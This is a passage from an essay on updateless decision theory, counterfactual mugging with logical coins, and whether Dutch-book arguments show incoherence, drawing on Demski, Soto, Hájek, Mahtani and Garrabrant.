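Choosing early does not mean ignoring later calculations. Suppose the agent expects two offers after it has calculated the digit. One is Omega's request for $10 if the digit is even. The other comes from a bookmaker who has not done the calculation and sells, for $4, a ticket that pays $10 if the digit is odd. If the price of "odd" on day m is 0.50, the values of some possible policies are:

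| Policy | From Omega | From the bookmaker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse Omega, buy only if the digit is odd | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| Pay Omega, always buy | $45 | $1 | $46 |
| Pay Omega, buy only if the digit is odd | $45 | $3 | $48 |

The last policy is the best. An agent that adopts it uses its calculation when dealing with the bookmaker, but pays Omega even after calculating that the digit is even.

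The result depends on the price of "odd" on the day the agent chooses. If that price is p, the digit works like a biased coin. Paying Omega $10 is then worth 100p − 10(1 − p) dollars, and the agent will pay up to 100p/(1 − p) dollars.

| When the agent chooses | Price of "odd" | Value of paying $10 | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too early, with a price that happens to be low | 0.05 | −$4.50 | $5.26 |
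| Too early, with a price that happens to be high | 0.95 | +$94.50 | $1,900 |
| After prices settle, before the digit is calculable | 0.50 | +$45 | $100 |
| After calculating that the digit is even | 0 | −$10 | $0 |

An agent that chooses its policy at a price of 0.95 will pay Omega $1,900 if asked, although that policy is worth −$900 at a price of 0.50. Learning later that 0.95 was a foolish price does not help if the policy already tells the agent to pay. An agent that chooses after doing the calculation gets nothing either way, because it refuses to pay if the digit is even, and so Omega pays it nothing if the digit is odd.

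Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because he has no principled way to decide when the agent should choose its policy. The agent needs to choose after prices have become sensible but before it learns the facts it should ignore. Choosing on an earlier day lets it treat easier calculations as coin flips, but also makes it take stranger possibilities seriously and delays the point at which its policies become reasonable.

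Richard Ngo, in a comment on the post, suggested adding a third stage, in which an even earlier set of prices would determine how to use the ones on day m. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but also give more influence to the earliest and silliest prices. The agent could also adopt a policy of waiting for better prices before it decides. But as Demski notes in a follow-up post, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, this only works if the agent's early beliefs correctly reflect how poor they are, which logical induction doesn't guarantee.

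Choosing a different day does not help with every problem. In one of Demski's cases, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying where it is. If the agent crosses while choosing at random, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only at random, so crossing would lead to 0. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So the agent can prove that crossing leads to 0, and it stays put. Using earlier prices only delays the discovery of this proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano said in a comment on the post that he did not believe it.

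### How much to learn

Soto thinks there is no general way to avoid the conflict between choosing too early and choosing too late. An agent bets at foolish prices when it has learned too little, and loses Omega's reward when it has learned too much. It could avoid both if it knew in advance which facts to learn, but to know this it would need to have already thought about those facts or been lucky with its prior. It also cannot learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

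An agent that can foresee where a fact will matter loses little, because it can plan to use the digit only when it deals with the bookmaker. Soto worries that agents usually cannot foresee this, and that they may be unable to correct a commitment based on a poor prior.

The danger is greater when several agents commit. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight. Suppose each gets 2 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. A driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability y expects 3y − 10(1 − y) from driving straight and 1 + y from swerving, so driving straight is better if y is above 11/12. If both drivers start with y at 0.95, each expects 2.35 from driving straight and 1.95 from swerving, and they crash if both commit on that basis.

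Thinking about the other driver for longer might have corrected the 0.95. But if one driver will swerve on learning that the other has committed, the other has a reason to commit first. Each driver therefore has a reason to decide early and not let later thoughts change the decision. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes two updateless agents in this position as in "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

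In the same post, Demski adds that separate agents may not share a prior. An agent that chooses by its prior can coordinate with versions of itself in other possible worlds because they all use the same prior. Two separate agents often have similar beliefs because they have learned about the same world for a long time. If they set aside what they have learned, they lose the main reason to expect their beliefs to match. Each can then choose a policy that is reasonable by its own prior but clashes with the other's policy.

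Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent does not refuse to learn. In his view, it learns by responding to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. It never needs to stay ignorant, except perhaps when someone else would punish it just for knowing something. Information cannot turn it against its past self or its counterparts in other possible worlds.

Soto accepted this account of updatelessness but replied that the agent still has to decide which of its actions should depend on which information. More dependence lets the agent respond better in some situations but lets other agents exploit it in others. No rule for balancing this benefit against this risk works for every prior, so agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

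The two offers in the earlier example support Yudkowsky's point, since the agent calculates the digit, profits from knowing it, and still pays Omega. But the example assumes that the agent already has a sensible price of 0.50 when it chooses its policy. The agent can improve its prior for a coin by thinking as much as it likes before it chooses, but the thinking that improves its prior for a digit of pi may also reveal the digit. Some calculations can therefore cost the agent money if it does them before choosing a policy, though it has no reason to avoid calculations afterwards.

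Soto was responding to the idea that superintelligent AIs will avoid such conflicts simply by being updateless. He doubts that more intelligence is enough, because smarter agents can find better ways to get a larger share as well as to cooperate. He thinks reaching good bargains is more like beating a copy of oneself at Go, which doesn't get easier as a player improves, than beating a human, which does.

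### Updating on some facts only

One compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations. This agent pays Omega if the game uses a coin and refuses if it uses a digit that the agent has calculated. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, but it gives up the $45 that the policy of paying was worth at the outset, unless it can commit to paying in advance. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski writes that being updateless still seems worthwhile for empirical facts but doesn't seem to make sense for logical ones. He is uncomfortable with this because he doubts that empirical and logical facts can be cleanly separated.

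An example in the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* shows why calculations are hard to separate from observations. A safe contains a fact about the world, and its combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Someone who hasn't solved the problem has ordinary empirical uncertainty about the contents, but can resolve it by doing the mathematics and opening the safe. Conversely, an agent can learn a digit of pi by reading it off someone else's screen. If a theory treats calculations and observations differently, the agent's betting price may depend on which category each case falls into.

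An agent could instead update on whatever Omega takes as given when predicting, as it did with the practice tosses of the biased coin. Suppose a quick test of the digit's parity is right 95% of the time. If the result is even, the probability that the digit is odd is 0.05, and paying is worth −$4.50 on average. If the result is odd, paying is worth $94.50 on average. An agent that pays only after an odd result therefore expects ½ × $94.50 = $47.25, more than the $45 it would expect from always paying.

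This assumes that Omega keeps the test result fixed when it predicts what the agent would have done had the digit been even. If Omega instead imagines the test being run on an even digit, the test would usually indicate even and the agent would refuse. When the digit is odd, Omega then pays only 5% of the time, and the same policy is worth $2.25.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, address a different gap in the prior, which is that a limited agent may have failed to think of a possibility at all. This is worse than giving it the wrong probability. When their agent becomes aware of something new, it revises its prior, then reconsiders its plan using the revised prior. LessWrong's reference page on the idea, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without updating fully on evidence. A later post, *Geometric UDT*, makes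 this concrete by having the agent's hypotheses bargain with one another.

An agent can make this kind of revision and still pay Omega. If it assigned ½ to each parity, it had already considered that the digit might be even, so calculating the digit raises no new possibility. But if it had committed to driving straight in Chicken without considering that the other driver might commit for the same reason, it could reconsider once it thought of this. Soto doubts that such revisions remove the conflict between learning and commitment, because the agent must still judge, from what it knows now, which commitments to leave open.

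## When a sure loss is a sign of incoherence

An agent that pays Omega after calculating that the digit is even loses $10 in every consistent world. Philosophers usually treat a sure loss like this as proof that an agent is incoherent, meaning that its credences break the axioms of probability. But this agent has the right credence about the digit, and it followed the policy that was best under its prior. Whether its loss shows incoherence depends on what the Dutch-book argument assumes.

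### Four premises

The argument starts from a theorem: betting prices that break the axioms of probability allow a Dutch book. To reach a conclusion about belief, it needs four further premises:

1. The agent bets at its credences.
2. Bets that are acceptable one at a time are acceptable together.
3. The bookmaker knows no more than the agent does.
4. A loss in every possible world shows that the agent has a defect.

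An updateless agent does not bet at its credences if its purchases affect its wealth in other worlds, and this can make it look incoherent when it isn't. David Lewis proved that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who plans to change their credences other than by conditionalizing. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) gives an example with three bets, and bets of the same kind work against an updateless agent in the barometer case. In that case, the barometer falls with probability 0.4, and rain has probability 0.75 if it falls. A predictor's reward of 0.10 when the barometer does not fall raises the agent's betting price to 0.90 when it does.

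Before anyone looks at the barometer, the bookmaker buys a rain ticket from the agent for 0.75. They agree to cancel the sale if the barometer does not fall. He also sells the agent, for 0.04, a side ticket that pays 0.10 if the barometer falls. Both prices match the agent's credences. If the barometer falls, he then sells the agent a rain ticket for 0.85.

| | Barometer falls | Barometer does not fall |
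|---|---|---|
| Side ticket | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Rain tickets, sold at 0.75 and bought at 0.85 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Total from the bets | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Payment from the predictor | 0 | +0.10 |
| Change in wealth | −0.04 | +0.06 |

The bets lose 0.04 in every world, yet accepting them all is worth 0.4 × (−0.04) + 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.02 under the prior. The agent's credence in rain after a fall is still 0.75, as conditionalization requires. It pays more than 0.75 because of the predictor's payment, which the bookmaker's accounts leave out.

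Philosophers call the premise about combining bets the package principle. It can fail for ordinary agents. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets, but not both. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, a post on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, makes the general point that buying the first bet must not change the expected utility of buying the second.

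A predictor can cause such a change. Suppose it pays the 0.10 only once, to an agent that would buy at least one ticket after a fall. The bookmaker offers a ticket on rain for 0.88 and a ticket on no rain for 0.38. Buying either one alone is worth 0.4 × (−0.13) + 0.06 = 0.008, but buying both is worth 0.4 × (−0.26) + 0.06 = −0.044. An agent that compares whole policies therefore buys one ticket and refuses the other. It doesn't need the package principle, because it calculates the value of each package directly.

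A bookmaker with better information can win money from an agent that has made no mistake. In another of Mahtani's examples, Betty knows that a fair coin has landed but has not seen the result. A bookmaker who has seen it waits until the coin has landed tails before selling her a ticket on heads for £0.50. She loses every time she buys, but her credence of ½ is coherent.

In his survey *Dutch Book Arguments*, Alan Hájek considers the restriction on the bookmaker unnecessary, because even a bookmaker who knows every outcome can exploit the agent only in the circumstances he knows to be actual. The agent would not have lost the same bets if things had turned out differently. This is true of a fixed set of bets, but a bookmaker can profit in every world by choosing different bets in different worlds. For instance, he can sell tickets on heads when the coin has landed tails, and tickets on tails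 when it has landed heads. An updateless agent can allow for this by including the offer in its observation o, so that P(H|o) reflects whatever the offer reveals about the bookmaker's information.

The premise that matters most for Omega's game is that a sure loss shows a defect. An updateless agent can accept this premise as long as a "sure loss" means a loss in every world to which its prior gives weight.

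### Why policy selection prevents some sure losses

Suppose there are finitely many policies and worlds, and let W be the set of worlds to which the prior gives positive weight. Let V(π, w) be the total change in the agent's wealth in world w if it follows policy π, including any rewards or fines from predictors. Suppose also that the agent can refuse all bets, and that this policy, R, costs it nothing in any world in W. Now take any policy π that loses money in every world in W. Each V(π, w) is negative, so

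Σ P(w) · V(π, w) < 0 = Σ P(w) · V(R, w)

Refusing every bet is therefore better than π, so an agent that maximises prior expected utility over whole policies never chooses π. The proof works for any number of bets and any method the bookmaker uses to choose them, as long as the worlds in W specify that method. It also doesn't require betting prices to equal credences.

Demski gives a similar short proof of a stronger result in *Complete Class*. If a policy is best under a prior that gives weight to every world, no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in one. An agent following such a policy therefore also avoids bets that can lose but can never win. Hájek calls a set of such bets a semi-Dutch book, and describes a conflict between avoiding them and conditionalizing. An agent that conditionalizes on seeing heads has credence 0 in tails, so it would give away a ticket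 that pays on tails, although it is logically possible that the ticket will win. The conflict disappears if we evaluate policies and assume the agent sees the coin correctly, because the agent then gives the ticket away only in worlds where the coin landed heads, and never has to pay out.

The guarantee fails if refusing is costly. If a gangster fines the agent $20 for refusing bets that are certain to lose $5, the agent should take the bets. The guarantee also fails for UDT 1.0, which can miscoordinate its choices as it did with the two buttons. Suppose a bookmaker makes two distinguishable offers and erases the agent's memory in between. Accepting both costs $1, accepting only one costs $10, and refusing both costs nothing. If the agent assigns probability 0.9 to accepting the other offer, it expects to lose $1.90 by accepting and $9 by refusing. It reasons this way both times, so it accepts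 both offers and is certain to lose $1, whereas UDT 1.1 refuses both.

Infinitely many offers cause a different problem. Hájek retells a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. Each piece is worth taking whatever else she does, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden, and that loss outweighs the apple. By comparing whole policies, Eve can rule out taking every piece, but she can't choose a best finite number, since taking one more would always be better.

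### Three sets of worlds

Even when the guarantee holds, it rules out only policies that lose in every world in W. The agent can still lose in every world in some smaller set, as the following cases show. The prior is the one the agent used to choose its policy, and we assume it gives no weight to a world where it both rains and does not rain.

| What the agent does | Loses in every world compatible with what it has seen? | Loses in every consistent world? | Loses in every world with prior weight? |
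|---|---|---|---|
| Buys tickets on rain and on no rain for 0.60 each | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sells a ticket in the morning and buys it back for more after seeing clouds | Yes | No | No |
| Pays Omega after the coin lands heads | Yes | No | No |
| Pays Omega after calculating that the digit is even | Yes | Yes | No |

The ticket in the second row comes from another of Mahtani's examples. In the morning, someone has a credence of ½ that rain will stop the cricket, and sells a ticket on rain stopping it for £0.50. Dark clouds then gather, their credence rises to ¾, and they buy an identical ticket for £0.75. They are now £0.25 poorer whether or not the match goes ahead. If the skies had cleared instead, which we can suppose was equally likely, their credence would have fallen to ¼, and they could have bought the ticket for £0.25 and been £0.25 better off. They only changed their mind in response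 to evidence, and if losing in every world compatible with one's observations were a sign of incoherence, almost anyone who learned anything would be incoherent.

So the loss after heads in counterfactual mugging does not show incoherence either. The payer is worse off in every remaining world, but so is the person who bought back the cricket ticket. The Dutch book argument therefore gives no reason to refuse Omega, though there may be other reasons.

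The digit is a harder case because the agent gains $100 only in a world that contains a contradiction. The agent's prior gives that world a weight of ½, so the protective result does not rule out paying. If only consistent worlds count, the loss is as certain as the one on the two rain tickets.

### Which worlds should count

The standard argument counts all logically possible worlds, but philosophers disagree about which worlds those are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "nothing is both red and green all over", which is a necessary truth but not a truth of logic. An agent that bets against it is certain to lose, even if its credences satisfy axioms that require certainty only about logical truths. Hájek points out that bets against water being H₂O are also bound to lose, given what water is, yet someone who hasn't studied chemistry can rationally be unsure. A sure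 loss is therefore not always a sign of irrationality.

Even if we restrict the test to logic, it demands a great deal. The classical axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, which Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, describes as an assumption of "logical omniscience". He thinks it very unrealistic to expect this of any rational scientist and calls for weaker axioms. He has a further reason from scientific practice. Astronomers knew about the anomalous motion of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's theory of gravitation explained it. Since they were already certain of the motion, conditionalizing on it could not raise the probability of the new theory. Eells favours the explanation that the scientists' new evidence was a logical relation between the theory and the old observations. But they could only discover this relation if they had not been certain of it before,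 which makes them incoherent by the classical standard.

By the same standard, anyone with a credence of ½ about a digit they haven't calculated is incoherent. If the digit is even, a bookmaker can buy a ticket on "even" from them for $0.50 and collect $1 in every consistent world. They could avoid a certain loss by guessing and setting their price at 0 or 1, but a bookmaker who knows the answer wins $1 if the guess is wrong, so their expected loss is still $0.50. The test therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that pays Omega after calculating the digit from everyone who hasn't calculated it, since they all fail.

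A more lenient test counts worlds that the agent considers possible, but without some restriction it is too lenient. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.4 to a world with rain, 0.4 to one without, and 0.2 to a world where it both rains and does not rain. Tickets on rain and no rain are then worth 0.60 each, and buying both for 1.20 is fair according to the agent's prior because both tickets pay out in the contradictory world. We could excuse almost any foolish bet by adding suitable contradictory worlds.

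Demski's *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* suggests that an agent's credences must respect the contradictions its search program has found so far. If the search has refuted not-φ, φ must have probability 1. If it has shown that φ and ψ contradict each other, the probability of "φ or ψ" must be the sum of their probabilities. This corresponds to a bookmaker who is as ignorant of logic as the agent. The three worlds in the rain example fail this test immediately, but a credence of ½ in each parity passes until the agent has calculated the digit.

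Demski did not show that an agent could always satisfy these conditions. When he extended the argument to changes in belief, he also had to let the bookmaker check results that the agent did not yet have. He admitted that his only justification for this was that the argument needed it.

Another difficulty is that some mathematical bets may never pay out. A bookmaker could sell an agent a ticket on "φ or not-φ" for 1, and buy from it a ticket on φ and a ticket on not-φ for 0.30 each. If someone settles φ, one of the tickets he bought pays 1, which covers the ticket he sold, and he is 0.40 ahead. But if nobody ever proves or refutes φ, he still pays 1 on "φ or not-φ" and collects nothing, so he loses 0.60. Demski concludes that in such cases the Dutch-book argument supports only a weaker rule, that the probabilities of two incompatible statements should add up to no more than the probability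 that one or the other is true. This doesn't affect Omega's game, because anyone with enough time can calculate a digit of pi.

For Omega's game, it matters more when we ask which worlds the agent considers possible. When the agent chooses its policy, it can't rule out either parity, so paying does not lose in every world. By the time it pays, it has ruled out "odd", and paying loses in every world that remains. But if we use only the remaining worlds, we also have to exclude the tails world in the original mugging, and the person with the cricket ticket counts as incoherent again. To call only the agent that pays over the digit incoherent, we would have to exclude worlds ruled out by calculation but keep those ruled out by observation. Someone who thinks agents should update on calculations but not on observations may accept this, though the two are hard to separate.

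Mahtani proposes a third test, which she models on a standard definition of logical inconsistency. Two claims are inconsistent if no interpretation makes both true, where an interpretation can change the meaning of every word except logical ones such as "all" and "not". Similarly, an agent is incoherent if it would accept a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of the claims involved. For example, someone with a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that they are not all mammals will pay £1.10 for two tickets that together return £1, whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean.

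Mahtani wanted to avoid condemning people as incoherent for being unsure of their own credences. Suppose Charlotte has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but is only 80% sure that this is her credence. A bookmaker who can see all her credences could buy a ticket on "my credence is 0.75" from her for £0.80 and collect £1. This is a Dutch book by the usual test but not by Mahtani's, because Charlotte would win if "credence" meant something else, such as half her actual degree of belief.

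A credence of ½ in "this digit of pi is even" looks coherent under this test, because "even" could have meant odd. Paying Omega passes for the same reason. But the result depends on how we word the bet. A short list of axioms is enough to calculate any digit of pi. Let A be the conjunction of these axioms and D the statement that the digit is even. If D is true, then "if A then D" is a truth of pure logic and holds under every interpretation. An agent with a credence of ½ in that conditional would sell a ticket that pays $1 if it is true for $0.50, and so lose $0.50 under every interpretation. Someone certain of A should think D and "if A then D" equally likely, yet a credence of ½ fails the test only for the conditional. Mahtani's test therefore still requires certainty about every truth of pure logic, however hard it is to prove.

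Mahtani discusses a related problem. "There are at least two things" contains only logical words, so it is true under every interpretation, and by her test a person who doubts it must be incoherent. She thinks such a person could be deluded but coherent. She suggests denying the bookmaker any knowledge that rules out a logically possible world. This helps with the number of things, but not with the digit, because no logically possible world makes "if A then D" false.

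I think possibility by the agent's own lights is the best of the three tests for updateless betting, provided that we apply it when the agent chooses its policy and exclude contradictions the agent has already found. It checks whether the agent's bets make sense given what it knew when it chose. But it is a weak check on the prior, since an agent can pass while giving far too much weight to the digit being odd.

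### A bookmaker who picks the digits

An agent can also have a poor prior about who is offering the bet. Suppose a bookmaker poses as Omega and chooses only digits he knows are even, so that an agent that always pays loses $10 every time, in every consistent world. Like Betty, the agent may have coherent credences, and its mistake, if it made one, was to trust the bookmaker.

Let s be the prior probability that the agent is facing this bookmaker rather than an honest Omega, who chooses digits without regard to parity. The agent cannot tell them apart, and refusing is worth nothing with either. Paying is worth −$10 with the bookmaker and $45 with the honest Omega, so the policy of paying is worth

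45(1 − s) − 10s = 45 − 55s

This is positive only if s is below 9/11, or about 0.82. The agent expects a request with probability s + (1 − s)/2, and K is 50(1 − s), so the price formula also gives its betting price, the most it should pay, as 100(1 − s)/(1 + s).

| Probability s of the bookmaker | Value of paying $10 | Most the agent should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$45.00 | $100.00 |
| 0.5 | +$17.50 | $33.33 |
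| 9/11 | $0 | $10.00 |
| 0.9 | −$4.50 | $5.26 |
| 1 | −$10.00 | $0 |

In this calculation, s is the probability of the bookmaker before Omega asks for money. The request is evidence for the bookmaker, because the bookmaker always asks and the honest Omega asks only half the time. After a request, the probability of the bookmaker rises to 2s/(1 + s), which is 0.9 when s is 9/11. An agent that used this updated probability in place of s would count the request twice, and would stop paying once s reached 9/13, or about 0.69.

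If the game is repeated, the agent can learn from earlier digits. Suppose s starts at ½ and every digit so far has been even. The probability that the agent faces the bookmaker is 0.80 after two digits and about 0.89 after three, so the best policy is to pay in the first three games and then refuse. A single odd digit would show that Omega was honest, and the agent could start paying again. This assumes that an honest Omega takes the record of earlier games as given when it predicts the agent's reply. A cleverer bookmaker could include some odd digits to avoid suspicion, but each would cost him $100. Against an agent that always pays, he makes a profit only if fewer than one digit in eleven is odd.

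The same caution applies to ordinary bets. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, points out that an offer is often evidence that the bookmaker expects to win. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in a proposition may therefore sensibly refuse to bet on it at 4 to 1, the odds that match their credence. Rees suggests refusing to bet either way when the odds fall within some range around one's credence. An updateless agent can do the same by choosing in advance how to respond to each offer, taking account of who would make it and when.

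### Whether a hypothetical loss is a reason

Most people will never meet a bookmaker who wants to make a Dutch book against them. Demski argues in *Complete Class* that this is a serious flaw in Dutch-book arguments. If only the consequences of an agent's choices matter, the fact that it would lose money in an imaginary betting game is no reason for it to be consistent in its real decisions. Hájek compares being consistent to avoid a Dutch book with avoiding Venice because you might die painfully there. Whether you should go depends on how likely that is and on what else Venice has to offer.

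The agent can also refuse to bet, or meet a bookmaker who buys tickets from it instead of selling them. An agent that prices rain and no rain at 0.60 each gains 0.20 if it sells both tickets. Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". If the mere possibility of a sure loss were a reason to obey the axioms, the possibility of a sure gain would seem to be a reason to break them.

The usual reply is that Dutch books display an inconsistency and do not predict a loss. This view goes back to Frank Ramsey, who introduced the Dutch book argument in 1926. He thought it absurd for someone's choice to depend on how their options were described, and mentioned the cunning bettor only afterwards. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, develops this reading. In his version, the bettor has no information about the world that the agent lacks, so the loss can come only from the agent's own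 evaluations. The agent that prices both rain tickets at 0.60 values the pair at 1.20, although together they guarantee a payment of 1. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency", meaning that the agent evaluates the same thing in two different ways at the same time. He considers it a flaw even if no bookmaker ever exploits it, though a large enough reward might make it worth having.

This answers Demski's objection as it applies to belief, and Demski agrees that Dutch books are better seen as illustrations of inconsistent belief. But it also weakens the case against the agent that pays Omega. After calculating the digit, the agent has a credence of 1 in "even" and 0 in "odd", and these credences obey the axioms. It pays because of how it ranks policies, so its loss does not reveal a fault in its beliefs.

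A critic could still accuse the agent of having a divided mind. The agent agrees to pay Omega $10 knowing that it will get nothing in return, but it would refuse to throw $10 into a river. It therefore seems to evaluate a certain loss of $10 in two different ways.

Whether paying Omega and throwing money into a river are the same option again depends on which worlds count. They have the same result in every consistent world, but the policy of paying Omega gains $100 in the inconsistent world where the digit is odd, while throwing money into a river gains nothing in any world. The original mugging has the same structure, except that the agent gains the $100 in a world that could have been actual. A critic who compares the options only by their results after the coin has landed will find a divided mind there too, and will have to find one in any agent that keeps to a policy after learning that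 it has lost.

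## Bets that depend on the agent's own choice

The agent's opinion of a coin, a hat or a digit of pi doesn't change it. The price formula relied on this, because it held the probability of H fixed while the agent chose whether to buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formula for the value of a bet also uses the same probability whether or not the agent accepts. But an agent can also bet on things it can change. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the agent goes to the beach this evening. The agent has no interest in the beach, and the bus costs $0.10. Even if it thought the trip very unlikely before the offer, it will pay up to $0.90 for the ticket, because it can buy the ticket and then go.

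Other bets concern what follows from the agent's choice. An updateless agent ranks policies by what it expects from each, which it can calculate by conditioning on the policy or by intervening on it. Several decision theorists have used bets on an agent's own choice to argue that an agent loses money if it lets the two calculations differ.

### Facts that depend on beliefs

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, claims that Bayesian probability is suited only to facts that an agent neither knows nor controls. He pictures the world as a network of nodes joined by arrows, with the agent as one of the nodes. Nodes with a path of arrows leading to the agent are in its past, and the agent observes them. Nodes that the agent has a path to are in its future, and the agent controls them. Garrabrant calls all other nodes "space-like separated" from the agent, a term from relativity for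 events that cannot affect each other. Because he defines past and future by these arrows rather than by physical time, an event in 1850 that made no difference to the agent's algorithm or observations counts as separate from the agent.

Garrabrant argues that the usual reasons to obey the axioms of probability don't apply to what an agent controls. One such reason is that if an agent's credences break the axioms, other credences would be more accurate in every world. This comparison keeps the facts fixed while the credences vary. That is impossible for a sentence like his example, "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence," because whether it is true depends on the agent's credence in it.

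If the agent's credence x is below ½, the sentence is true and the agent's Brier score is (1 − x)², which is more than 0.25. If x is ½ or more, the sentence is false and the score is x², which is at least 0.25. The agent does best at exactly ½. The sentence is false at that credence, which looks like a reason to lower the credence, but lowering it makes the sentence true.

A bookmaker whose only information is the agent's credence x in the sentence, and who trades at that price, makes at least $0.50. If x is below ½, the sentence is true, so he buys a ticket on it for x and collects $1. If x is ½ or more, the sentence is false, so he sells the ticket for x and pays nothing. This can happen even when the agent's credences in the sentence and its negation add up to 1, as the axioms require.

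Several commenters objected to Garrabrant's claim. One pointed out that someone who sees a coin land under a hand doesn't know the result, although the toss is in the past. Garrabrant had already suggested dividing such events into a part the agent observed and a part separate from the agent. Someone replied, conceding that this isn't always possible. If a coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some of the tosses, the bias has affected what the agent saw, but the agent still needs a probability for the bias. The commenter who described the hidden coin also objected that most of the future, such as the date when the Sun will engulf the Earth, doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. This misses Garrabrant's point, since he would count that date as separate from the agent, not part of its future.

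The commenter also argued that Bayesian probability can handle facts that depend on beliefs if we include the agent in the model. An observer who knows the agent's credence can use such a model to work out whether Garrabrant's sentence is true. The model is less useful to the agent, because for every credence the agent might adopt, it returns 0 or 1, and never the credence itself. Another reader thought the post described a common misuse of Bayesian updating rather than a failure of the theory.

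### Two bets on one choice

Demski's argument concerns an agent that has to choose an act a and receives an outcome with utility U. Its conditional expectation E[U | a] is what it would expect on learning that it does a. Its counterfactual expectation E[U | do(a)] is what it thinks would happen if it did a, according to whatever theory of counterfactuals it uses. Demski (2019), in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, claims that a bookmaker can exploit an agent if these expectations differ for an act that it might take. ("CDT" stands for causal decision theory, but Demski uses it for any theory that evaluates acts by counterfactuals.)

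His example is Death in Damascus, in which Death waits for the agent in whichever city he predicts it will choose. In a version with money, a predictor who is never wrong has put $6 in one of two boxes, choosing the one it expects the agent to leave closed. The agent can open one box for free, and thinks it is equally likely to open the left or the right. Conditional on opening the left box, it expects to find nothing. But opening a box doesn't move the money, so a causal agent calculates that either box is worth ½ × $6 = $3.

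The bookmaker lets the agent add a side bet to its choice. The bet costs $1 and pays $3 if the agent finds the money. A causal agent values this at ½ × 3 − 1 = $0.50 and accepts. After the agent chooses a box, but before it looks inside, the bookmaker offers it $0.50 in return for a promise to pay $3 if the money is there. The agent now treats its choice as evidence, so it is sure the box is empty and accepts. The two $3 payments cancel out, so the agent has lost $0.50. Even if the agent foresees the second bet, it has no reason to refuse the first, because the bookmaker will offer the second either way.

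A commenter doubted that this would always work when the two expectations differ. Suppose an agent can take a left path worth 0 or a right path worth −10, and it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it, with the damage worth −1,000. Its counterfactual expectation for the right path is about −10, but its conditional expectation is −1,010. To profit from the difference, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right. He might offer a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit by a ray. But the right path is then worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1 to a healthy agent, so it will go right. Going right is then no longer evidence of a ray, so there is no difference between the expectations for the bookmaker to exploit.

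Demski replied that the bookmaker could keep the stakes too small to change the decision, and could sell the first bet before the agent decides. He developed this idea into a revised argument in 2020. In the example with the boxes, if the agent opens the left box, the bookmaker's first bet now pays $3 minus whatever the agent finds. The bet therefore pays $3 if the left box is empty and costs the agent $3 if the money is there. If the agent opens the right box, the bet is void. The bookmaker sells this bet for $1 before the decision and offers to buy it back for $0.50 as part of the decision.

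| When the agent values the bet | Value to a causal agent | Bookmaker's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | ½ × (3 − 0) = $1.50 | Sells for $1 |
| While considering the left box | 3 − 3 = $0 | Buys back for $0.50 |
| While considering the right box | $0, because the bet is void | Buys back for $0.50 |

Before deciding, the agent treats its choice like any other uncertain event and expects the left box to be empty if it opens that box. While deciding, it uses its counterfactual expectation of $3, so the bet looks worthless to it. It therefore sells the bet back whichever box it opens, and loses $0.50.

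In general, the bookmaker sells a bet on the difference between U and the agent's counterfactual expectation for a, in the direction that the conditional expectation favours. Before the decision, the bet is worth

P(a) × |E[U | do(a)] − E[U | a]|

and the agent will buy it at any lower price. At the moment of decision, the bet is worth 0 to the agent whichever act it considers.

Demski argues that the bookmaker doesn't cheat, because the bookmaker needs only the agent's expectations and its probability for the act, which the agent also knows. Demski also rejects the defence that the agent learns something between the two bets. The agent observes nothing in between, and someone who knows they will sell a bet back at a loss whatever they learn shouldn't buy it.

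Another commenter asked whether buying the bet might change what the agent goes on to do. Demski said he assumes it does not. He added that ordinary Dutch-book arguments make a similar assumption, and that small bets should not change a decision unless two acts are exactly tied. The two boxes in the example are tied, but selling the bet back is worth $0.50 whichever box the agent chooses, so the tie remains.

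### Acts the agent will not take

The argument works only if the agent gives the act a positive probability. Otherwise the conditional expectation is undefined and the bet is worth nothing. The possible profit also shrinks as that probability falls. If the agent thought it was only 1% likely to open the left box, the bet would be worth $0.03 before the decision instead of $1.50. Demski suggests that limited agents might reasonably tolerate larger differences between their two expectations for acts they are very unlikely to take.

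Rare acts also make it doubtful that the loss is certain. One commenter considered an agent that explores by occasionally acting at random. It buys a bet on an act that it would take only at random, then chooses a different act and sells the bet back at a low price. This sale loses nothing if the agent does what it chose, since the bet can't pay out in that case. The bet was valuable because the agent might act at random, and when it does, it may still hold the bet. The same is true in the cosmic ray example.

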